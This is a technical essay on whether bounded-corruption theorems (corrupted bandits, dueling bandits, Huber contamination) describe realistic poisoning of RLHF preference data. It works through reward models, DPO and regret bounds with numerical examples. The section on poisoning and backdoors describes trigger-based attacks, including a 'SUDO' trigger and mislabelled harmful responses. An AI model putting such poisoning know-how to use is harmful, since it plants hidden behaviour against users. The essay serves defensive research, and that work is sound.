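# Whether bounded-corruption assumptions capture realistic threats to preference training data

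## Preference data and the case for bounding its corruption

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking which one a person or an AI model preferred. Developers train language models on these data after a much larger first round of training on ordinary text. They use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when some of the labels come from other AI models.

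Anyone who controls the labels has some control over the model. Since 2018, a line of mathematical work has studied learners whose feedback an adversary has partly falsified, and several recent papers in it cite language models as their motivation. The theorems show that if the adversary can corrupt only a limited amount of the feedback, the learner does nearly as well as it would have on clean data. Whether the ways people might tamper with preference data, or simply get it wrong, fit the theorems' assumptions is a separate, largely empirical question.

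### From a label to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the standard pipeline to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. Earlier teams had used the pipeline for narrower tasks, such as summarising text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first helped write example answers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine responses yields 36 of them. Two contractors agreed on the better response about 73% of the time.

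Labs now buy much of their preference labelling from outside firms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, and half a million dollars as a small order. Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer one response to another, and developers then reduce the rating to a choice between the two. The "chosen" response is only the preferred one of the pair, so it may still be incorrect. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public.

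In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One response follows the rule and the other ignores it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 people compare the two poems and 73 prefer the one that follows the rule.

To turn such votes into scores, developers mostly use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and sets the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

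$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of zero makes the label a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The goldfish votes therefore correspond to a gap of about 1 in favour of the obedient poem.

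Real datasets seldom contain a hundred votes on one pair. In the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, worked with, a single annotator wrote each prompt and also judged the two responses. Developers therefore need something that carries over from the pairs people have judged to pairs nobody has seen. That is the job of the reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. Its training minimises, on average over all records,

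$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response with the winning label, $y_l$ the other one, and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. Suppose the network already puts the obedient poem ahead by 1. A label that agrees costs it 0.31 and pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27 (the slope of the loss). A label that disagrees costs 1.31 and pushes the other way with a force of 0.73. So a false label on a pair that the network ranks correctly pulls almost three times as hard as a true one.

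The last step trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the language model's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The usual algorithm for optimising this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, PPO adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. No human judges these responses, and in this stage a label influences the language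 model only through its effect on the reward model.

There is a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy for this objective has an explicit form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the policy: $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another. Rafailov and colleagues put the result into the Bradley–Terry loss and got direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

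$$-\log \sigma\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big), \quad\text{where}\quad h(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model or newly generated responses. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the update is larger when the current model ranks the two incorrectly.

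In the goldfish example, suppose the reference model writes each of the two poems half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. With a reward gap of 1, PPO and DPO both aim at a model that writes the obedient poem 88% of the time. If someone flips ten of the 73 votes for that poem, the gap shrinks to 0.53 and the model writes it 74% of the time. With 23 flips the model writes the two poems equally often, and with 46 it writes the obedient one only 12% of the time. In this toy case, at least, the damage is small when few labels are false and grows as more are flipped. The theorems on corrupted feedback formalize this intuition as a guarantee.

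### Bandits, duels and regret

Most of the theorems concern bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. A learner has a set of actions, called arms, and each arm gives random rewards with an average the learner does not know. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. It must divide its rounds between trying arms it knows little about (exploration) and pulling the one that has done best so far (exploitation).

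A learner is usually judged by its regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. If two actions give average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the learner chooses the worse one in 200 rounds out of 1,000, its expected regret is 20. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

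In many applications, people can compare two outcomes but can't put a number on either. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the dueling bandit, which models this setting. The learner picks two arms per round and sees only which one wins. Regret here counts the shortfall of both arms, so it is zero only when the learner compares the best arm with itself, which gives it no information. The best arm is also harder to define than with numerical rewards, because preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such circles by giving each option a single number.

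From there it is a short step to language models. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that first sees a context $x_t$ and then picks two actions $a_t$ and $b_t$. The probability that $a_t$ wins is $\sigma(r^*(x_t,a_t) - r^*(x_t,b_t))$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. Read "prompt" for context and "response" for action, take the logistic function for $\sigma$, and this is the Bradley–Terry model again. Write $\Delta_t(a)$ for the shortfall of an action $a$ in round $t$, that is, the true reward of the best action for that context minus the true reward of $a$. The regret over $T$ rounds is then

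$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\Delta_t(a_t) + \Delta_t(b_t)\big).$$

If the obedient goldfish poem is the best possible response, with a reward of 1, and the other poem has a reward of 0, each round that compares them adds 1 to the regret.

Language model developers describe their work in similar terms. Ouyang and colleagues call the setting of their PPO stage a bandit environment, in which the model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) both treat the most widely used RLHF objective as a contextual bandit with a KL penalty. Bandits are attractive because they are among the simplest forms of sequential decision-making, and much can be proved about them.

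Dueling bandits match preference training only loosely in one respect, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. A dueling bandit gets its labels as it goes and chooses what to compare next, whereas preference training typically uses a fixed batch of comparisons. Weekly deliveries from a vendor fall somewhere in between. A parallel set of theorems covers the fixed batch, where the adversary may alter a share ε of the records, called the corrupted fraction, before the learner sees any of them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proves several of these theorems. Because there are no rounds to sum over, its theorems bound the suboptimality gap, which is the expected reward that the learned policy loses compared with a target policy.

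### Poisoning and backdoors

Security researchers study the same data by attacking it. Data poisoning means altering or adding training examples to change what the trained model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it among the threats to the integrity of generative models.

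A backdoor is a behaviour that the trained model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a whole situation. Rando and Tramèr mostly used the word "SUDO". They acted as a malicious annotator who adds the word to prompts and labels the more harmful response as the better one. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, chose a sentence that any user might type, "I need an honest answer, no games." In the goldfish setting, an attacker could add an odd word to a batch of prompts that contain a rule, and mark the poem that breaks the rule as the winner in each. If the attack works, the finished model follows such rules for everyone except a user who types the word.

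Researchers measure success by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Sanderson and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ inserts the trigger into a test prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of responses that count as bad. They also run the test prompts without the trigger, since a backdoor is hard to notice only if the model otherwise behaves normally.

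### From click fraud to language models

The theory of corrupted bandits began with more mundane problems, such as click fraud. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a website that picks an advertisement for each visitor and earns money when the visitor clicks. A competitor can send a bot that repeatedly calls up one advertisement without clicking on it, until the site's algorithm decides that the advertisement is worthless. The paper's other examples include fake restaurant reviews and email spam. In each, most of the data follow a stable pattern and a small part is false. Standard bandit algorithms perform badly on such data because they base most decisions on a few early observations, so a handful of false ones can make them permanently drop the best arm. The paper presents an algorithm whose losses grow gradually with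 the total amount of corruption.

Later authors applied the idea to preferences and gave language models as a reason. Di and colleagues worry about adversaries who deliberately submit misleading preferences so that a model comes to favour harmful content. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) opens with much the same concern. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) are instead concerned with annotators who mislabel some data because they have personal biases, misread ambiguous prompts or lack training. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider an adversary who sees each true label and may flip it, but no more than $C$ times in all, where $C$ is the corruption budget. Their regret bound has one term that would be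 present even with clean data and another that grows in proportion to $C$.

These are theorems about idealised learners. Getting from them to a statement about an actual language model takes five premises.

1. The amount of corruption is small, and somebody knows a limit on it. Ni and Lai hand their algorithm the number $C$ in advance, and Mandal and colleagues do the same with ε. Bukharin and colleagues require that the number of wrong labels grow more slowly than the dataset, which means that their share must tend to zero.

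2. The attacker has no more knowledge or power than the model grants. In the setting of Di and colleagues, the adversary sees both responses and the true label, and its only decision is whether to flip that label. Mandal and colleagues allow more. Their attacker inspects the whole dataset first and may then rewrite the responses as well as the labels, within the share ε.

3. The loss that the theorem bounds is the harm that matters. Regret adds up lost reward over all rounds, and the suboptimality gap is an expected value over everything the policy might meet. Ni and Lai bound something a little different, a regret based on the average return in the worst cases, where the user of the theorem decides what share of cases counts as the worst.

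4. The real learner behaves like the estimator in the theorem. Di and colleagues give less weight to comparisons in directions where their estimate is still uncertain. One of the methods of Mandal and colleagues sets aside the share ε of records that fit worst. Both assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues was a neural network with six billion parameters, which they trained on the plain loss with none of these precautions. So either developers adopt the robust estimators, or ordinary training has to withstand corruption about as well as they do.

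5. The rest of the data is honest. In the theorems this means more than good intentions. Every label that the adversary leaves alone has to be a random draw from the preference model, with one true reward behind all of them. Two labellers who disagree are no problem in themselves, because the Bradley–Terry model expects some disagreement. Labellers who share a leaning towards long or flattering answers, a pattern Lambert warns about, are a different matter, since the theorem would count their leaning as part of the true reward.

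Conclusion: the trained model is nearly as good as one trained on clean data.

The first, second and fifth premises describe the data, and the fourth describes the learner. If these four hold, a theorem applies and the loss it bounds is small. The third premise lets us infer from a small loss that the harm is also small. If any of the five is false, the conclusion might still be true, since a model can resist poisoning for reasons that no theorem covers, but the evidence would have to come from experiments.

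## Total corruption budgets and what they guarantee

The oldest way to bound an attacker in this literature is to give it one allowance for the entire run. Lykouris and colleagues did this for a bandit with $K$ arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In round $t$ every arm $a$ has an honest random reward $r_S^t(a)$, and the adversary may replace it with another value $r^t(a)$. The corruption budget $C$ limits the changes over all rounds:

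$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a \big|r^t(a)-r_S^t(a)\big|\le C.$$

The budget counts the total size of the adversary's changes. Erasing one click uses 1 unit, and lowering a restaurant's score from 0.8 to 0.5 uses 0.3. If the adversary alters several arms in the same round, only the largest change counts. The definition allows the adversary to use its budget at any time, and against ordinary algorithms its best plan is to use it at the start.

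### Why a few hundred bad rounds are enough

Active arm elimination, a standard method for clean data, pulls the arms in rotation and tracks the average reward of each. It puts a confidence interval around each average, with a half-width of roughly $\sqrt{\log T/n}$ after $n$ pulls. Once two intervals no longer overlap, the algorithm permanently drops the arm with the lower average. An arm whose true average is $\Delta$ below the best one is dropped after about $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls. Each pull loses $\Delta$ in expected reward, so the total loss from that arm is about $\log T/\Delta$, which is tiny compared with $T$.

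Suppose a site has a million visitors and two advertisements, which visitors click 60% and 50% of the time. If the half-width is exactly $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, the algorithm shows the worse advertisement about 5,500 times before dropping it, losing about 550 clicks. If a competitor erases every click on the better advertisement, its average is 0 while the other's is 0.5. The intervals then separate after about 220 showings of each, and the algorithm drops the better advertisement. The competitor can stop after erasing about 130 clicks, because the algorithm never shows that advertisement again and so can't collect the evidence to correct its mistake. The site loses close to 100,000 clicks over the remaining visitors.

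The attack works in general, and corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to $\log T$ is enough. Some algorithms, such as EXP3, withstand it because they assume no pattern in the rewards. But their regret guarantee is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ even without corruption, because they cannot take advantage of mostly honest data.

### Layers, subsampling and recourse

If the learner knows $C$, the repair is simple. A total change of $C$ can move the average of $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$, so Lykouris and colleagues widen each confidence interval by that amount. The best arm then survives with high probability. But wider intervals delay every elimination, even when nobody attacks.

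To avoid this, "Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions" runs two copies of the elimination algorithm side by side. In each round, the slow copy chooses the action with probability $1/C$. Otherwise the fast copy chooses, using ordinary confidence intervals. The adversary cannot predict which copy will choose, so on average only about one of its $C$ units of corruption reaches the slow copy. With probability $1-\delta$, the slow copy receives no more than $\ln(1/\delta)+3$ units while it is still exploring. For $\delta=0.01$ that is less than 8 units, however large $C$ is, so widening the slow copy's confidence intervals slightly is enough to account for it.

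When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too. Suppose the adversary tricks the fast copy into dropping the best arm. The fast copy then keeps pulling a bad arm until the slow copy drops it. The fast copy then has no arms left, so the learner plays an arm that the slow copy still keeps. Ignoring logarithms, the slow copy needs about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls to drop the bad arm and moves once in $C$ rounds, so the learner may pull the bad arm for $C/\Delta^2$ rounds and lose $C/\Delta$.

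The full algorithm does not need to know $C$. It runs about $\log T$ copies, called layers, and layer $\ell$ moves with probability $2^{-\ell}$. For a million rounds that makes about 20 layers. Every layer with $2^\ell\ge C$ receives only a constant amount of corruption on average, and nobody has to know which layers those are. When any layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it as well, which Lykouris and colleagues call a global elimination. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is then

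$$O\left(\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{K\,C\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta)\right),$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta(a)$ is the shortfall of arm $a$. The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors, $\widetilde O(\cdot)$ leaves out logarithms as well, and $\Omega(\cdot)$ does for lower bounds what $O(\cdot)$ does for upper ones.

Lykouris and colleagues prove that no algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data can make the damage grow more slowly than $C$. Such an algorithm can test the worse of two arms only about $\log T/\Delta^2$ times, so there must be a long stretch of rounds in which it hardly tests that arm. The adversary corrupts everything before that stretch so that the best arm looks like the worse one. During the stretch, the algorithm rarely tests the best arm and doesn't discover the mistake. With constant probability it loses an amount proportional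 to $C$, even if it knew $C$ from the beginning.

A better algorithm can reduce the factor that multiplies $C$. The BARBAR algorithm, from Gupta, Koren and Talwar's *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), never drops an arm permanently. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before. Within an epoch it picks arms at random and gives an arm with an estimated shortfall of $\hat\Delta$ about $1/\hat\Delta^2$ pulls. The estimates come only from the previous epoch, and an adversary that uses $C_m$ of corruption in an epoch of $N_m$ rounds can distort them by at most about $2C_m/N_m$. To maintain the same distortion, it therefore needs about four times as much corruption in each new epoch.

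BARBAR's regret is $O(KC)$ plus $\widetilde O(\sum_a 1/\Delta(a))$, the usual regret on clean data. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the 130 erased clicks add about 2,600 to the regret under the earlier bound and about 260 under BARBAR's. On the hardest clean problems, corruption adds almost nothing to BARBAR's regret until $C$ reaches about $\sqrt{T/K}$, while the earlier guarantee gets worse as soon as $C$ exceeds a constant.

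### Flipped comparisons

Pulling a bad arm at least shows the learner how bad that arm is, but a duel, which compares two options, may reveal nothing about the best option if both are poor. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, proved the first guarantee for learning from corrupted duels. They assume that one option beats each of the others more than half the time. In each round the adversary sees how every possible duel would turn out and reverses as many outcomes as it likes, and $C$ counts the reversals. They show that earlier dueling algorithms can suffer linear regret after on the order of $\log T/\Delta_{\min}$ reversals, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest margin by which the best option wins.

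Their own algorithm uses ideas from BARBAR. It compares a current favourite with randomly chosen challengers and replaces the favourite when a challenger leads in their head-to-head record. The corruption adds a term of order $K^2C/\Delta_{\min}$ to the regret. Only reversals of duels that involve the true best option count towards this $C$, so an attacker that only changes the ranking of the other options does not increase this term.

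Agarwal and colleagues also give a short argument for why some damage of order $C$ is inevitable. Suppose 73% of people prefer the obedient goldfish poem to the other one. An adversary that flips 46 of every 73 votes for it makes the data look exactly as if 73% preferred the other poem and no votes had been corrupted. With $C=1{,}000$, it can keep this up for about 2,200 duels. During that time no learner can tell the two cases apart, so favouring either poem is wrong in one of them. If the learner loses the better poem's margin over one half each time it enters the worse poem in a duel, its losses in the two cases add up to $C$, so it loses at least 500 in one of them. If people were split 51 to 49, the adversary would need only two flips per hundred duels and could last for 50,000. The losses would still add up to $C$, because the smaller loss per mistake is offset by the larger number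 of duels.

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, proved a better bound with a much simpler method. They run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one picking the left option and the other the right, and each copy treats a lost duel as a bad reward. Because each copy faces another that keeps changing its behaviour, the algorithm must handle both random and adversarial rewards. Corruption adds $2C$ to the bound on expected regret, compared with about $1{,}000\,C$ in the bound of Agarwal and colleagues when there are ten options and $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$.

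An earlier bound for ordinary bandits grows only with $\sqrt C$, but Saha and Gaillard explain that it measures the learner's performance on the corrupted feedback. Someone training a language model wants to know how well the model serves people's true preferences, so the relevant figure is $2C$. In simulations with ten options, Saha and Gaillard flipped each label with a probability of 20% or 40%. All the algorithms did considerably worse than on clean labels, and theirs did best. Random flips are a mild test, though, since an adversary would choose which labels to flip.

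### Weighting each comparison by its uncertainty

All these guarantees have a clean-data term that grows with $K$, the number of options. A language model has more possible responses than anyone could list, and many prompts never recur. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features avoids this problem. If the vector $\phi(x,a)$ lists $d$ features of prompt $x$ and response $a$, the reward is $\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,a)\rangle$, and the learner has to find only the $d$ unknown weights in $\theta^*$, however many responses there are.

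Di and colleagues work in this setting. Each flipped label counts as a change of size 1, so their $C$ is the number of flips. False labels are most dangerous on comparisons unlike those the learner has already seen. If it has thousands of comparisons about length and only three about rhyme, one false label about rhyme can badly distort its estimate. For this reason, some earlier algorithms for linear rewards had regret bounds in which $C$ multiplied $\sqrt T$.

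He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, turned the product into a sum by giving such observations less weight. Di and colleagues applied the idea to comparisons. Their algorithm first takes the difference between the two feature vectors, $\phi_t=\phi(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_t,b_t)$. The label provides information only along this direction. If two poems differ only in whether they obey the rule, the learner can use the label to learn only about the value of obedience.

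The algorithm also keeps a matrix that records how much evidence it has in each direction,

$$\Sigma_t=\lambda I+\kappa\sum_{i<t}w_i\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a starting value, $w_i$ is the weight of an earlier comparison and $\kappa$ is a constant of the preference model. The uncertainty of a new comparison is $u_t=\sqrt{\phi_t^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\phi_t}$, which is large in directions with little evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The weight of the comparison is

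$$w_t=\min\{1,\ \alpha/u_t\}$$

for a threshold $\alpha$. The learner then fits $\theta$ to all the labels so far by solving

$$\lambda\theta+\sum_{i<t}w_i\big(\sigma(\phi_i^\top\theta)-o_i\big)\phi_i=0,$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the observed label favours the first response and 0 otherwise. Apart from the weights and the $\lambda$ term, this is the usual Bradley–Terry fit. To choose the next pair, the algorithm adds up the estimated rewards of the two responses, plus a bonus proportional to the uncertainty of comparing them, and takes the pair with the highest total.

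A flipped label changes $o_i$ by 1, so it shifts the sum in the equation by $w_i\phi_i$. That shift is at most $w_iu_i$ when measured on the same scale as the uncertainty, and the weights are chosen so that $w_iu_i\le\alpha$. All $C$ flips therefore contribute at most $\alpha C$, wherever the adversary places them. Di and colleagues set $\alpha=\sqrt d/(C\sqrt\kappa)$, so $\alpha C$ equals $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$. The randomness of honest labels already causes an error of that size, up to logarithmic factors.

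The weights have a price, because the algorithm cannot tell a false label in a new direction from an honest one. With $d=10$, $C=1{,}000$, $\lambda=1$ and $\kappa=0.105$, the threshold $\alpha$ is about 0.01. The first comparison in a fresh direction, if $\phi_t$ has length 1, has an uncertainty of 1 and so counts for 1% of a vote. Further comparisons in that direction gain weight slowly, and it takes about 200,000 of them before one counts in full. The learner has to make up for this caution with more data, and the result is a regret of

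$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}+\frac{dC}{\kappa}\right).$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ on any comparison. When nearly everyone prefers the same response, the logistic curve is almost flat, and the labels give little information about the size of the reward difference. Di and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most 1 and that $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$. Rewards then differ by at most $2B$, so the slope can be as small as $1/(2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B})$.

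The matching lower bound is of order $(d\sqrt T+dC)/\kappa$, and its proof shows why the budget $C$ is multiplied by $d$. Suppose one of $d$ responses is better than the others, which are all equally good, and the adversary knows which one it is. Whenever the learner compares that response with another, the adversary replaces the label with a coin toss, until it has done so $C$ times. Until then every comparison looks like a coin toss, so the learner would have to test each of the $d$ responses about $C$ times to be sure of finding the best one.

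The hard case in this proof uses a linear link function instead of the logistic curve. For the logistic curve, Di and colleagues have a second algorithm that estimates the slope separately for each comparison. It removes $1/\kappa$ from the term that grows with $\sqrt T$, but $1/\kappa$ stays in the corruption term. An adversary that sees each pair before deciding whether to flip its label can save its flips for the pairs where the curve is flattest.

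### A million comparisons

For example, a million comparisons with $d=10$ and $B=1$ give $\kappa\approx0.105$. Each of the two responses in a round can fall short by at most 2, so the regret cannot exceed 4 per round, or 4,000,000 in total. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Flipped labels ($C$) | Share of all labels | Clean term | Corruption term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95,000 | 0 | 95,000 |
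| 1,000 | 0.1% | 95,000 | 95,000 | 190,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 95,000 | 476,000 | 571,000 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 95,000 | 4,762,000 | 4,857,000 |

If one in a thousand of the million labels is false, corruption adds as much to the regret bound as learning does. With one in two hundred, the bound is six times its clean value. It reaches the largest possible regret at about 41,000 flips, or 4.1% of the labels, so with one false label in twenty it guarantees nothing. If forty contractors, the number OpenAI hired to train its model, shared the work equally, each would supply 25,000 labels. If one of them flipped every label, the bound would be about 2.5 million, more than half of the maximum regret.

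The choice of $B=1$ is also generous. It implies that at most 88% of people agree on which of any two responses is better, whereas nearly everyone prefers a sensible answer to gibberish. With $B=3$, agreement can reach 99.75% and $\kappa$ falls to 0.0025. The corruption term for 5,000 flips is then about 20 million, although the regret cannot exceed 12 million.

The missing constants are also large. With the proof's constants restored and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for $B=1$ and a million perfectly clean comparisons is about 6 million, already above the maximum possible regret. Worst-case bounds are often this loose, and the actual regret may be far lower. In experiments on synthetic data, the algorithm of Di and colleagues did better than other dueling algorithms under several kinds of adversarial feedback. But the theorem only limits how damage grows (twice as many flips add at most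 about twice as much damage). It doesn't provide a figure that a developer could rely on for a dataset of this size.

### When nobody knows the budget

The weights depend on $\alpha$, which depends on $C$, but a developer who buys labels from an outside firm cannot look up $C$. Di and colleagues, following He and colleagues, therefore let the user choose a tolerance $\bar C$ in advance and compute $\alpha$ from that.

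If the true $C$ is no larger than the tolerance $\bar C$, the regret is $\widetilde O(d\sqrt T/\kappa+d\bar C/\kappa)$. The second term remains even if no corruption occurs. In the example, a tolerance of 5,000 raises the regret bound on clean data from 95,000 to 571,000.

If the true $C$ is larger than $\bar C$, the guarantee weakens to $O(T)$, or linear regret. The proof for this case uses only the fact that the learner can lose at most a constant amount per round. A learner set to tolerate 5,000 flips therefore has no useful guarantee at 5,001, but the proof does not show that its performance collapses there.

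He et al. proved a limit on how much unknown corruption an algorithm can adapt to when facing a strong adversary, which sees the learner's choice before acting. Let $R$ be an algorithm's worst-case regret over $T$ rounds of clean data. Once $C$ reaches the order of $R/d$, there is some problem on which that algorithm has linear regret. The best possible $R$ is about $d\sqrt T$, so no algorithm can be near-optimal on clean data and still guarantee sublinear regret once $C$ is of order $\sqrt T$. In the example, that is around 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels.

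The intuition is close to that of Lykouris and colleagues. An algorithm that loses little on clean data can't spend many rounds on actions that look bad. It has roughly $R$ such rounds to spread over $d$ directions, so it tests some direction only about $R/d$ times. In a second possible world, the best action lies in that direction. An adversary that sees each choice can corrupt only those tests so that they look as they would in the first world. This takes a corruption budget of about $R/d$. The algorithm never finds the best action and keeps losing for the rest of the run.

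One of two ways around this result is to accept worse performance on clean data. He et al. note that an algorithm whose regret on clean data is of order $T^{0.75}$ might still have sublinear regret when $C$ is well above $\sqrt T$. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) tunes an older dueling method based on gradient descent for corruption of unknown size, using a parameter between 0 and 1/4. It proves that for some simple preferences, the tuned method's regret is at least of order $T^{0.75}$ even without corruption. Over a million rounds, $T^{0.75}$ is about 32,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

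The other way to avoid needing to know $C$ is to assume a weaker attacker. BARBAR, the layered algorithm and the dueling algorithms for $K$ options all do this, requiring the adversary to choose its corruption before it sees the learner's choice. Research on the stronger attacker continues, most recently in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026).

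He and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong model of the reward is a special case of corruption, so it uses up the budget even when nobody sabotages the data. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by up to $\varepsilon$ in each round, then $C$ can be as large as $\varepsilon T$. An error of 0.01 per round would be remarkably small for any list of features meant to capture what people like in a text. Over a million rounds, it amounts to a $C$ of 10,000, which is ten times the limit of about 1,000.

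The $\sqrt T$ limit also allows a smaller share of corrupted labels as the dataset grows. Leaving out constants again, it is 1% of 10,000 labels, 0.1% of a million, and 0.01% of a hundred million. Ordinary labelling mistakes do not become rarer as the dataset grows. If annotators get 1% of labels wrong, a hundred times as much data contains a hundred times as many wrong labels.

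## Corrupted fractions and per-round rates

Developers seldom know how many labels in a delivery are false, but they may have some idea of the share. Most work on fixed datasets therefore uses a corrupted fraction ε instead of the budget $C$. The phrase "a fraction ε of the data is corrupted" can mean three quite different assumptions, and developers can infer very little about the harshest from a guarantee under the mildest.

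### Three meanings of one percent

Under random label noise, every label flips with probability ε, whatever the record contains. Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is a mixture of two sources,

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q.$$

Each record comes from the honest distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise from $Q$. The attacker may pick any $Q$ but must do so before seeing the records, and can't remove honest ones. Under strong contamination, the attacker reads the finished dataset of $N$ records and then rewrites any $\varepsilon N$ of them.

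Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, 50 of them about rhyme, and ε is 1%. Random noise flips about 100 labels, and there is a 60% chance that none of them concerns rhyme. A Huber attacker can make all of its roughly 100 records about rhyme, outnumbering the honest ones, but about 50 honest ones remain. A strong attacker can rewrite all 50 honest records about rhyme and still have 50 rewrites left, and no algorithm can recover the evidence those records held.

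Mandal and colleagues call their assumption the Huber model, but their attacker reads the dataset before rewriting it. This is strong contamination, so their theorems cover a more powerful attacker than the name suggests. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* makes the same assumption and calls it strong contamination. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let the attacker read the whole dataset but change only the labels.

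### A constant rate is a growing budget

Over $T$ rounds, a rate of ε amounts to a budget of $C=\varepsilon T$. Putting this into the regret bound of Di and colleagues from the previous section and dividing by $T$ gives a bound on the average loss per round:

$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{d}{\kappa\sqrt T}+\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\kappa}\right).$$

The first term shrinks as data accumulate, while the second stays constant. In the earlier example of a million comparisons with half a percent of labels flipped, the two terms are 0.095 and 0.476. With a hundred million comparisons, the first falls to 0.0095 and the second is still 0.476.

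Whether corruption has a fixed budget or a constant rate depends on the threat. An intruder who tampers with one delivery has a fixed budget, and later deliveries dilute the damage. A dishonest annotator who labels the same share of every weekly batch corrupts data at a constant rate, and under these bounds, more data from the same workforce doesn't help.

### The least common records

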